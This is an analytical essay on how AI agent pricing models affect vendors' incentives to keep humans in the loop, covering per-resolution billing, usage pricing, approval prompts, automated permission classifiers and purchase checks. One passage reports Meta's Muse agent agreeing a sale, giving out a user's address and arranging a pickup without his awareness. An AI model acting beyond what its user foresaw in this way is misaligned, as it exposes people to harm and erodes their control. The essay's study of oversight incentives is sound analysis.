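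Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, lists its Help Agent at $2 per resolution in *Agentforce Pricing*. A Salesforce executive told Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, that the company bills for a session only if the customer and the agent exchange at least two turns of messages and the customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative. The session must also end without an escalation, unless the final feedback is explicitly positive.

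Zendesk, which sells customer service software, charges for its AI agents' work only when a resolution is "Verified". According to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), this means that the agent handled a meaningful request and further signals confirmed a satisfactory outcome. Macha's *Zendesk AI pricing*, a guide from another software vendor, gives the price as $1.50 per resolution bought in advance and $2 for each one beyond the customer's allowance. Customers pay this in addition to paying for seats, according to Zendesk's listing on the AWS marketplace.

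Sierra, which builds customer service agents for large brands, agrees with each customer on what counts as an outcome, such as a resolved conversation or a cancellation the agent prevents. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives no rates.

| Product | Price per outcome | If an employee takes over | If the customer goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 for most outcomes | Free, unless the deployer planned the handoff | Usually billable after an answer |
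| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Free, unless final feedback is explicitly positive | Billable after a real exchange |
| Zendesk | $1.50 or $2 | Free | Billable only if Zendesk verifies the resolution |
| Sierra | Negotiated | Free "in most cases" | Depends on the contract |

### What a higher resolution rate is worth

Suppose a business sends Fin 100,000 conversations a month. The business pays $49,500 if Fin resolves 50% of them and $64,350 if it resolves 65%, so the higher rate earns the vendor an extra $14,850. Salesforce also sells agents at a flat $2 per conversation, and under that plan the business would pay $200,000 at either resolution rate.

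Most of the extra $14,850 is probably profit, because the vendor already pays for computation when its agent fails to resolve a conversation. If an employee's time costs $5 per conversation (an invented figure), the 15,000 extra resolutions also save the business $75,000 in staff time, and it pays the vendor about a fifth of that.

At the same price, a seller earns less by charging per resolution than per conversation, but its revenue then rises as the agent improves. When it launched the Help Agent, Salesforce (2026) reported that its agents had resolved 70% of the 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. A customer with that resolution rate would pay 30% less at $2 per resolution than at $2 per conversation.

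Outcome pricing also leaves the vendor unpaid when its agent fails. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive recalls that buyers in early 2023 were reluctant to pay for something that might not work. Paying per resolution let them try the agent without trusting it first. It also gives the vendor a reason to judge its agent accurately, because a vendor that overrates its agent pays for a lot of computation and earns nothing from the conversations that employees have to finish.

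That reason is weaker than it looks, because a failed attempt costs the vendor little more than an immediate escalation. If the agent has only a 10% chance of giving an answer the customer accepts, and the vendor earns $1 when it does, trying brings in about 10 cents on average, while escalating immediately brings in nothing. As long as the computation costs less than 10 cents, the vendor profits from letting the agent try, even though this wastes the time of nine customers in ten.

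A penalty for failed attempts would change this. If the vendor owed the business $2 for each failure, it would profit from trying only when the chance of success was above about 67%. Neither Fin's nor Salesforce's published rules describe such a penalty.

Customer satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of what the deployer wants. If Fin gives a refund the company didn't owe and the customer thanks it, the exchange counts as a confirmed resolution, and the deployer pays $0.99 on top of the refund.

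### Customers who give up

The extra 15,000 resolutions in the example might come from a better agent, an agent that is slower to hand customers over to a human, or a looser definition of "resolved".

Fin charges for some conversations that most people would call failures. Sher confirms that the deployer pays if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer. According to the same page, there is no charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human, with one exception. If the deployer has switched on a setting that collects information before the handoff, and the customer goes silent at that point, Fin still counts the conversation as resolved. This exception isn't described for Fin on other companies' help desks, where a customer's request for a person means no charge.

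Fin's marketing describes a stricter standard than the one it bills by. Its *Per-Resolution vs Per-Conversation* claims that Fin counts only resolutions where "the customer's issue was confirmed solved", but Fin also charges for assumed resolutions.

Salesforce's pricing has a similar gap. The company announced that deployers pay nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy", but it can detect unhappiness only if the customer expresses it. If a customer exchanges enough messages with the agent and then says nothing for two hours (ten minutes on a phone call), the deployer pays $2. Martin asked whether this would apply to somebody who closed the tab and went to a competitor. The executive replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next.

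Silence is hard to interpret because people who get a good answer often leave without saying thank you. If the vendor charged only for resolutions that customers confirmed, it would probably go unpaid for a lot of Fin's useful work. But under the current rules, the vendor earns $0.99 when a customer goes silent and usually nothing when a customer asks for a person. If 5% of the 50,000 resolutions in the example were customers who had given up, the business would pay $2,475 a month for them.

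The vendor's judgement matters most in setting when Fin hands a customer to a human without being asked. By default, Fin hands over customers who seem frustrated, at no charge. If the test for frustration were slightly less sensitive, some of those customers would stop replying instead of being handed over, and the deployer would be charged and might not notice the change. There is no evidence that the vendor has done this, and deployers can write their own escalation rules. The vendor also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and lets deployers inspect every conversation they paid for.

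Evidence that vendors have wrongly counted customers' issues as resolved is mostly anecdotal. In a discussion under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, one customer wrote in May 2024 that Zendesk had credited the customer's bot with around 1,300 resolutions in 30 days, "a lot of them" false. The business had an allowance of 210 a month and hadn't changed the bot, which it had used for years. It expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. Complaints like this show that errors happen, but nobody appears to have published an independent error rate for any of these vendors.

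Zendesk has since tightened its rules. According to Zendesk, the launch rules already required 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation of whether the bot's response was relevant. Since May 2026, Zendesk has separated Verified resolutions from "Contained" ones, in which the agent handled the request without a person but nothing further confirmed success. Contained resolutions are free. Zendesk also stopped charging for some automatic replies and, in a separate update, began showing customers which tickets it had counted (Zendesk, 2026). Zendesk still verifies resolutions itself, so the seller judges its own agent here too.

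The same update made Zendesk's agents look more autonomous. The automated resolution rate on the customer's dashboard used to count only Verified resolutions, and it now also counts Contained ones. If an agent handles 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are Verified and 200 Contained, the rate rises from 30% to 50% with no change in the agent, and Zendesk still bills for 300 resolutions. A vendor may therefore have a marketing reason to report more work without humans even when its pricing gives it no reason to.

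Disputes over these definitions will probably continue. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects "haggling over definitions and fuzzy math". If a customer disputes a charge, Salesforce offers transcripts to show that it applied its rules correctly, but these don't help a customer who objects to the rules themselves.

### Charging for a planned handoff

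Fin originally charged only for resolutions. According to *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?*, a guide from its competitor My AskAI, Fin replaced "resolutions" in late 2025 with a broader category called "outcomes". Outcomes now include a "Procedure handoff", in which Fin carries out steps that the deployer has set up to end with a person or another workflow. For example, Fin might collect an order number and photos of a broken product, then pass the case to the claims team.

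Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* argues that such a handoff is valuable if it is "the right outcome for your business". That is reasonable, since collecting the details saves the claims team time. But the change also let the vendor charge more without automating more. If 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations end in planned handoffs, the new category adds $9,900 to the monthly bill.

The change removes the vendor's financial reason to keep people out of these cases. Under the old definition, when a deployer decided that employees should finish a certain type of case, the vendor lost $0.99 in revenue on each one. Now it earns $0.99 whether Fin resolves the case or hands it over as planned.

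Other handoffs remain free, and whether the deployer pays can depend on where it wrote the instruction. A deployer pays for each billing dispute that Fin passes to an employee under a Procedure, but pays nothing if the same instruction is in the escalation rules for its whole account. The vendor would therefore gain from encouraging deployers to use Procedures.

Fin's most expensive outcome also often ends in a handoff to a person. Fin charges $9.99 for identifying a promising sales lead and sending them to the next step, which may be a call with the deployer's sales team. It charges $0.99 for turning away an unsuitable lead, which requires no further work from the sales team. In sales, at least, the price depends more on the value of the result than on the absence of a human.

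### When longer runs use more tokens

Under usage pricing, the seller and customer don't have to agree on what counts as success, because the customer pays for tokens whether or not the agent finishes the task. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage pricing. Its October 2026 filing reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, with $13.06 billion from usage and $3.22 billion from subscriptions, according to 极客公园 (2026), in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* ("After reading the prospectus, I finally know why Anthropic doesn't care about users").

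Removing an approval prompt doesn't necessarily increase the number of tokens an agent uses. If a developer answers each prompt within seconds, the agent does about the same work either way. Revenue rises only if the prompt would have left the agent idle, or if the user starts more tasks because each one needs less attention.

Stopping for approval could greatly reduce the seller's revenue from overnight work. Kai Zhou's overnight agent at Nuro worked for seven hours. If it had stopped for an approval after 15 minutes, the seller would have earned 1/28 as much from that night's work, assuming the agent used tokens at a steady rate.

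The seller also earns money from unattended runs that go wrong. Suppose a task should take 1 million tokens, but the agent misunderstands it and uses 3 million before anybody looks. If the user throws the result away and runs the task again correctly, the seller has sold 4 million tokens instead of 1 million. A supervisor who spotted the mistake early would have reduced both the customer's bill and the seller's revenue. In the short run, usage pricing rewards the seller for a lack of oversight even when the customer gains nothing.

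In the longer term, waste gives customers a reason to leave, and competition pushes sellers to make their agents more efficient. Anthropic states in its IPO filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). When customers pay by usage, Anthropic therefore earns about 40% less per task, so they would need to run about 67% more tasks for it to earn as much as before. Unattended work is one way to reach that volume, because a person can supervise only so many tasks.

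A vendor that charges per outcome benefits when models get cheaper. If the cost of running its agent falls by 40% and it still charges $0.99 per outcome, it keeps the saving until competition forces its price down.

So far, usage seems to be growing faster than prices are falling, at least in one set of figures. In July 2026, the number of tokens used through Vercel, a software company that also gives developers access to Claude, rose by 59% while spending rose by 37%, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That implies the average price per token fell by about 14%.

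### What Anthropic's customers spend

In the third quarter of 2026, people on Claude's Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent under $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Enterprise users on Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month. Press reports of Anthropic's filing have drawn attention to this gap, which compares the average for one group with the top 5% of the other. The typical Claude Code user presumably spent much less than $1,500 a month.

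The comparison still suggests that coding agents can consume far more computation than office work. It doesn't show how much of the spending comes from unattended work, because a programmer supervising several sessions all day could also have a large bill. The spending figures from He and colleagues don't separate supervised from unattended work either.

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to 极客公园. Greater autonomy may be part of the reason, along with better models and more employees using them.

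A direct test would compare what otherwise similar customers spent with and without approval prompts. Anthropic has the data but doesn't appear to have published this comparison. Its total revenue can't show whether customers spend more without the prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, and revenue growth slowed to 45% that quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to competition from OpenAI and dissatisfaction with some of Anthropic's models. Auto mode might have raised usage, but by too little to show in total revenue.

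### Resistance to large bills

Unattended agents can spend money as well as save time. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's claim that one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. That would be nearly a fifth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of the year, so I would treat this second-hand claim with some caution. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing.

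Forrester expects Anthropic to prioritise lower costs for Claude Code over new capabilities in the near term. Customers can also limit their spending by supervising their agents more closely. A finance department may not care whether anyone reads each shell command, but it will want to stop an agent that runs up charges all night on a task worth $50. Usage pricing therefore limits the seller's gain from autonomy, because the runs that bring in the most revenue can also lead the customer to set a budget or require approval for long tasks.

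Despite this resistance, the two largest sellers of coding agents, Anthropic and OpenAI, have moved towards usage pricing. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* describes how, in spring 2026, both companies moved to charge business customers standard token prices instead of offering heavy discounts. Both also released new models at higher prices that April. These changes tied each developer's revenue more closely to what its agents do, although the companies may simply have wanted to stop underpricing computation.

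### When an agent replaces the people who pay for seats

If a firm with forty users lets ten of them go because agents can do their work, a seller that charges per seat loses a quarter of its revenue from that firm. Sierra argues that this creates a conflict for older customer service vendors, because their customers need fewer seats as the vendors' agents improve.

Sierra competes with those vendors, and its argument leaves out how much they can earn from resolutions. Sierra puts the cost of a seat at "thousands of dollars annually". If a seat costs $3,000 a year, or $250 a month, a vendor that charges $1.50 per resolution replaces that revenue once its agent resolves 167 conversations a month, or about eight per working day. A vendor that charges for both seats and resolutions therefore gains when its agent replaces an employee who handled more conversations than that, though the lost seat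 reduces the gain.

A vendor that charges only for seats earns nothing directly when its agent finishes another task. It might still improve the agent to win customers from rivals or to justify a higher price per seat.

Flat subscriptions can even make long runs unprofitable. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month and an hour of agent work costs the seller $2 in computation (both figures are invented). A seven-hour overnight run costs the seller $14, so eight of them cost $112, more than the monthly fee. The seller's profit therefore falls as the customer trusts the agent to do more work alone. Salesforce takes on this risk with an add-on that gives employees unmetered use of its agents for $125 per user per month.

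Sellers can protect themselves by capping subscribers' use or by charging for use beyond an allowance. They can also use the subscription to attract customers who later pay for usage. Anthropic excludes individual subscribers from its net revenue retention figure because, it says, a fixed price doesn't reflect how customers expand or reduce their use. The company earns nothing extra from these subscribers' unattended work until they move to a more expensive plan.

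### Which sellers have a direct tie

The table compares what a seller earns from one more task under each form of pricing.

| Charge | Example | Effect of one more task finished without a person | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per resolution | Fin | Adds $0.99 | Direct |
| Per conversation | Salesforce's $2 plan | Adds nothing | None |
| Per action | Salesforce's credits, at about $0.10 for a typical action | Adds revenue only if the agent takes more actions | Indirect |
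| Per token | Claude at standard prices | Adds revenue only if the agent does more work than it otherwise would | Indirect |
| Per user, unmetered | Salesforce's $125 add-on | Adds computing costs and may reduce the number of users | None, or negative |

Salesforce appears four times, counting its Help Agent, so whether revenue is tied to the absence of a human depends more on the contract than on the company or the technology. Many buyers also have no outcome-based contract. In a survey of 830 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 18.7% of enterprises used outcome pricing, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?*.

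Mainly application vendors tie revenue directly to the absence of a human. Anthropic's revenue breakdown has no category for outcomes, and the changes Willison describes at OpenAI concern token prices. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft could still have private contracts that pay for results. Fin is a partial exception. Salesforce (2026), which agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion, says Fin's agent runs on a proprietary model. This makes Fin a model developer as well as a vendor, though it sells a specialised service.

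An analyst interviewed by Morningstar expects customers who now pay by usage to move to paying for each completed task. This would fix one of the worst features of usage pricing, that developers earn money from wasted runs. But it would also give developers a direct financial reason to finish tasks without a person and to be lenient about which tasks count as finished. Coding would be a difficult place to start, because a change can pass its tests and still contain a fault that nobody finds for months.

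For now, a model developer can benefit from outcome pricing without sharing the vendor's risk. A vendor that rents a model and charges per resolution pays the developer in full for tokens even if an employee ends up handling the conversation, so the vendor loses money on that attempt.

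## Whether buyers want unattended agents and rivals compete on autonomy

A developer earns more from unattended work only if customers leave its agents alone. Many customers do, at least for some tasks, but it's less clear why they turn off approval prompts. Some may not care about oversight, which rewards developers for removing checks, while others may want the same protection for less effort, which rewards developers for building better checks.

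### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study is still the most detailed evidence on behaviour. Claude Code users who had completed 750 sessions gave full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Most customers probably use the agent much less. People who never trusted it may also have quit early, so the rise doesn't show that individual users changed their habits.

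Most contact between users and the agent seems to be about direction rather than permission. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). When Claude stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These figures probably leave out many of the harness's automatic permission prompts. Even so, an agent that never needed approval would still need its user fairly often, particularly for difficult work, since Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

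Long runs were rare at the time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of turns had become somewhat shorter again since mid-January, as the number of users doubled. But the study predates auto mode and measured only interactive sessions, so it missed jobs that people start without an interface and leave running.

Data from Anthropic's API is broader but less detailed. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes saw a human where there was none. But some customers may review the work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

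The 0.8% share of irreversible actions has similar limits. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for far more than one that sends a single contract. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results and undo most mistakes. Customers in law or finance may be slower to let an agent work unattended, because checking its work can take as much expertise as doing it.

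### What three customers keep for themselves

The customers in Vorwerck's account of auto mode are enthusiastic about unattended work, but all of them restrict it.

| Company | What agents do without approvals | What people still approve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Kai Zhou's own coding, and overnight experiments to improve measured scores | Comments on colleagues' code |
| Gusto | Compiling daily notes from work tools, and changes that span several codebases | Chad Kunsman's work on production infrastructure |
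| Garner Health | Researching and carrying out coding tasks | Messages to other people |

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has spread the agent most widely through its workforce. It gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive parts of their jobs. In its engineering teams, an agent picks up a task, gathers context, challenges its own assumptions and then writes the code. It pauses for a person only when it needs context it can't find. But Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, has set auto mode not to approve anything Claude would send to another person, such as an email. He told Vorwerck that he dislikes having Claude act for him in those conversations.

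The work these companies reserve for people either reaches someone else or involves a live system. An engineer can fix a bad edit to a draft in a few minutes, but a colleague may read a bad message before anyone can withdraw it. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it, instead of letting the agent ask for approval.

Anthropic's marketing would be unlikely to feature companies that tried auto mode and gave it up, so other customers probably leave more work to people than these three do. Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of one Gusto team's session transcripts since mid-May included a blocked action. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, which it could be, but the team didn't say how many of those actions would have done harm.

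### Surveys and permission studies

There seem to be few surveys of how much unattended work businesses want. In a 2025 survey of practitioners, cited in Anthropic's study, Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tended to be simple and supervised by people. IBM found in a survey reported by Fortune (2025) that only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return, and that even fewer were scaled up. That is a reason for buyers to be cautious about AI in general, but it is weak evidence of whether they want more or fewer human approvals.

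The evidence on what individuals will permit is better. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imagined personal assistant to share their data with other services. When the agent made mistakes, fewer participants were willing to let it apply their permissions automatically. Participants also often granted more access than they should have, or less than the task needed.

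Their choices were fairly predictable, however. A model that learned from each person's earlier decisions, and from those of similar people, predicted new decisions with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 66.9% without any history for that person. Software like this could spare people most of the prompts while roughly respecting their wishes. But it would get about one decision in seven wrong, which is a lot when a mistake reveals someone's medical records. The study also covered only data sharing in hypothetical situations, and people may be stricter about an agent that spends their money or writes to their boss.

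### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known case of a business automating heavily and then hiring people again. In 2023 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to Gizmodo. Klarna froze hiring, and by 2024 he was boasting that its workforce had shrunk from 3,800 to 2,000, which he attributed to natural attrition rather than layoffs.

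The effort centred on customer service. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Klarna said that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology dealt with roughly two thirds of customer conversations in the month after its launch, or 2.3 million. That December, an AI-generated copy of Siemiatkowski presented the company's results, and he took this as proof that AI could eventually do every job.

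In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again. He admitted that the push had gone "too far", according to McKay's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. He now wanted customers to know that there would always be a human if they wanted one.

The reversal was smaller than it sounds. If the assistant handled two thirds of conversations in its first month, people still handled more than a million. heise online's *After AI offensive* points out that customers never had to rely on AI alone, because several thousand human agents remained. That is more than Klarna's whole reported workforce, so most of them presumably worked for contractors. Some of the new hiring was also meant to replace people rather than AI, since Klarna intended its recruits, who would work remotely and log in on demand, to take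 over from those contractors eventually.

Klarna also kept automating. By early 2026 its assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time human agents, according to Sacra. Siemiatkowski had described human contact as a "VIP" service, and ITPro's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski might be calming his tone on AI replacement* raises the concern that this will leave ordinary customers with worse service than those who pay.

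Klarna's customers wanted to be able to reach a person, not to have a person approve what the AI says. A business can meet that demand by making it easier to transfer to a person, while still leaving most conversations unsupervised. The case also shows how late a deployer may learn that it has automated too much. Klarna publicised its savings well before it admitted that quality had suffered, and it gave no figure for how much.

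### What developers claim about unattended work

Developers compete to offer agents that need less attention. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it argued that approving every edit and command meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". OpenAI and Meta make similar promises about their personal agents, which handle errands and office work across a user's apps. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September 2026, and says a Dot "can work towards your goals 24/7" (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*).

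Meta had launched its own agent, Muse, three weeks earlier. Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises that the agent "actually does the work". *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta also said Muse "advances the work on its own", and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that everyone's agent would work around the clock.

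| Developer | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode | A measurement across all Claude Code usage |
| Anthropic | An agent at Nuro worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | One run, described by a customer |
| OpenAI | Dots can work "24/7" | A description of the service, not a measured run |
| Meta | Everyone's agent "will work 24/7" | A prediction by Zuckerberg |

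Only the ninefold figure was measured across many users, and it measures time between interruptions rather than useful work. A company could truthfully say that an agent works all day and night if it checks an inbox once an hour. None of the four claims includes the share of long runs that failed or did harm.

How long an agent runs is also a poor guide to what it is allowed to do. When the user isn't working with a Dot, it reads the user's connected apps to look for ways to help, but only with tools that can't change anything. It can therefore run all night and do much less damage than a coding agent could do in ten minutes with the password to a live database. So a developer can advertise more hours of unattended work without giving its agent any more power.

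### Why METR's time horizon doesn't measure safe running time

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, publishes the best-known figure that sounds like a measure of unattended work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's study cites an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models can handle longer tasks, but a deployer still couldn't use the figure to decide how long to leave an agent alone.

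One reason is that the hours measure how long a task takes a person. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or spend all night failing at a one-hour task.

Another is that a 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work. Suppose the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work that a task contains. A model with a time horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

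2^(−t/h)

With a five-hour horizon, the model would have a 90% chance of success on tasks of up to about 46 minutes, and a 99% chance only on tasks of up to about 4 minutes. Real failures don't follow this formula exactly, but deployers can probably rely on the model only for tasks far shorter than five hours.

The time horizon also counts all failures the same, whether an agent gets stuck and leaves a note or deletes a customer's records. METR's tests have no real-world consequences, so two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in how much damage they would do at work.

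An agent can, however, safely run for much longer than its horizon if its mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect. Nuro's overnight agents, for example, can fail repeatedly and waste little more than computation, because the bad attempts are easy to discard.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on the gap between METR's figure and how long Claude runs in practice, though it acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. Its other evidence is that Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

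That is encouraging, but Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well, and the models may have improved over those months. Fewer interventions in December don't show that the ones in August were unnecessary. Customers who hold back may want better than 50% odds of success, and a company that sells tokens has an interest in persuading them to hold back less.

### How Dots and Muse handle purchases

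Dots and Muse both stop before they spend the user's money, even though they are described as working day and night. A Dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed, which could help settle a dispute over who was responsible.

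Muse has a similar rule. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Users can read a log of the agent's actions, take over its browser or stop the task. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) adds that a second agent, Sentinel, helps make sure Muse isn't doing anything online that the user hasn't approved.

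OpenAI has kept this kind of approval since its first web-browsing agent, Operator, although reviewers disliked it. In 2025 Operator was supposed to ask before submitting an order or sending an email. Futurism complained that this "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user, though its *Double Agent* called the human check "unequivocally a good thing" for safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that Operator's successor, ChatGPT Agent, asked before purchases and refused high-risk tasks like banking. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, it could in some cases go ahead with less important steps if the user didn't respond.

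By November 2026, OpenAI was advertising security checks on purchases as an advantage. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents Wallet as the first that both hides card details from agents and "requires a security check for every purchase". Competition between OpenAI and Meta hasn't yet led either company to drop approvals, at least for purchases. Developers don't compete only on autonomy in coding either, and Anthropic has published comparisons of its automated check with OpenAI's.

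Purchase approvals probably survive because they cost so little. If a user takes 30 seconds to check an order and values an hour at $30, the approval costs 25 cents. If a wrong order would cost $50 in money and trouble, approvals pay for themselves as long as they catch at least one wrong order for every 200 orders checked. Shoppers can also judge what they're approving better than most people who approve shell commands, because they know what they wanted to buy. But they still have to read the order, because, as GeekRadar points out, the price can look right when the shoes are the wrong size.

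Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to stop approving each purchase over time and let agents buy on their own, within limits users set on spending, categories or time periods. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, also describes giving the agents more control as the goal. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, so it earns nothing directly when a sale goes through without approval. If it starts taking one, it will lose that cut whenever a user abandons a purchase at the approval screen.

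OpenAI doesn't profit from longer runs by Dots either, at least from subscribers who pay a flat fee, because it pays for the hours they work. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company limited Dots at first partly because they use so much computation. In December, after making them more efficient, OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. The promise of an agent that never stops working may still attract subscribers.

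Other companies also limit how far this competition can go, because they can refuse to deal with an agent however much its user trusts it. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, according to Constantin. Schwab and JPMorgan block them too.

### Why messages are harder

An agent can ask for approval just before it makes a purchase, but a conversation often has no obvious point for asking. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots ask before sensitive actions. In an example that Reynar takes from OpenAI, a tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. That works well for a single document, but if an agent is haggling over a price, its user would have to approve every reply, which would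 save little effort over writing them.

Muse users can let the agent read their email without letting it send any. But someone who grants permission to send may not foresee everything the agent will agree to. In September 2026, within days of Muse's US launch, a user named Matt Robb posted screenshots of what the agent had done with his Facebook Marketplace listing. It had negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, given out his address and arranged a pickup, and Robb hadn't realised anyone was coming.

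Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Meta was investigating. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authority Robb had already given it. If Robb had given it that authority, a rule against exceeding permissions wouldn't have helped. Requiring approval for purchases wouldn't have helped either, because Robb was selling. Sending a stranger to someone's home can matter more than ordering the wrong shoes, yet the agent did it through ordinary messages. Magnussen's rule at Garner Health, that a person approves every message to somebody else, would have prevented this but also removed much of the reason to use the agent.

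### Air AI and exaggerated claims

Autonomy is attractive enough to buyers that regulators have accused at least one vendor of exaggerating it. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold AI tools and coaching to small businesses. The FTC (2025) alleged that, since at least February 2023, Air AI had deceptively marketed coaching, support services and licences to resell them. Air AI's main attraction was "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the alleged deceptions included claims that the tool could operate autonomously and let buyers avoid hiring employees.

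The case settled in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* reports that Air AI collected about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses.

The case is only modest evidence that buyers will pay for autonomy, because many customers may have paid instead for Air AI's alleged promise that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days. The case may also do little to restrain larger developers. A business can tell whether a product has replaced its receptionist, but it would struggle to prove that an agent doesn't "work towards your goals 24/7".

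### Less oversight or less effort

Zhou's first solution at Nuro is good evidence that some buyers want oversight to take less work. Nuro's engineers hated answering approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them altogether. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Zhou had started building a substitute for it. His prototype sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved the 90% that were routine and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack.

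Kunsman at Gusto wanted the speed of bypassing permission checks without the danger. He didn't want longer runs, since he works in bursts of about 20 minutes. Research on older voice assistants, which Wu, Yang and colleagues cite, similarly found that people wanted control but disliked frequent prompts. They preferred software that managed permissions with few interruptions.

But plenty of people accept less protection to save effort. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions still started with permission checks bypassed, although Anthropic had begun offering auto mode, which avoids most prompts but keeps a check. Some of those users may have been working in a sandbox, and some may not have had access to auto mode on their plan. The rest bypassed the checks even though they could have used auto mode.

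Auto mode has since become the default, so users' behavior can now help show why they bypassed the checks. If most of those users now leave auto mode on, they probably wanted less work, but if they still bypass the checks, they care more about speed than protection. Anthropic could publish the share who have switched but doesn't appear to have done so.

For now, buyers seem mostly to want to spend less effort on oversight, while keeping people involved where a mistake would affect someone else or be hard to undo. That gives developers a reason to build automated checks, but a weaker reason to build good ones. Customers notice immediately when the approval prompts stop, but most can't tell whether the check that replaced them catches 90% of harmful actions or 20%.

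## Whether developers have put caution before revenue

Most buyers can't tell a good automated check from a poor one, so a lot depends on how careful developers are without pressure from customers. If revenue distorts a developer's judgement, the developer would probably remove approvals first for the customers whose extra usage earns it the most, and do so before unfavourable evidence arrives. It would also probably prefer inexpensive precautions and interpret ambiguous findings in whichever way costs it less. If revenue doesn't distort its judgement, the developer would probably give up money or publish embarrassing results at times, and slow down when the evidence gets worse.

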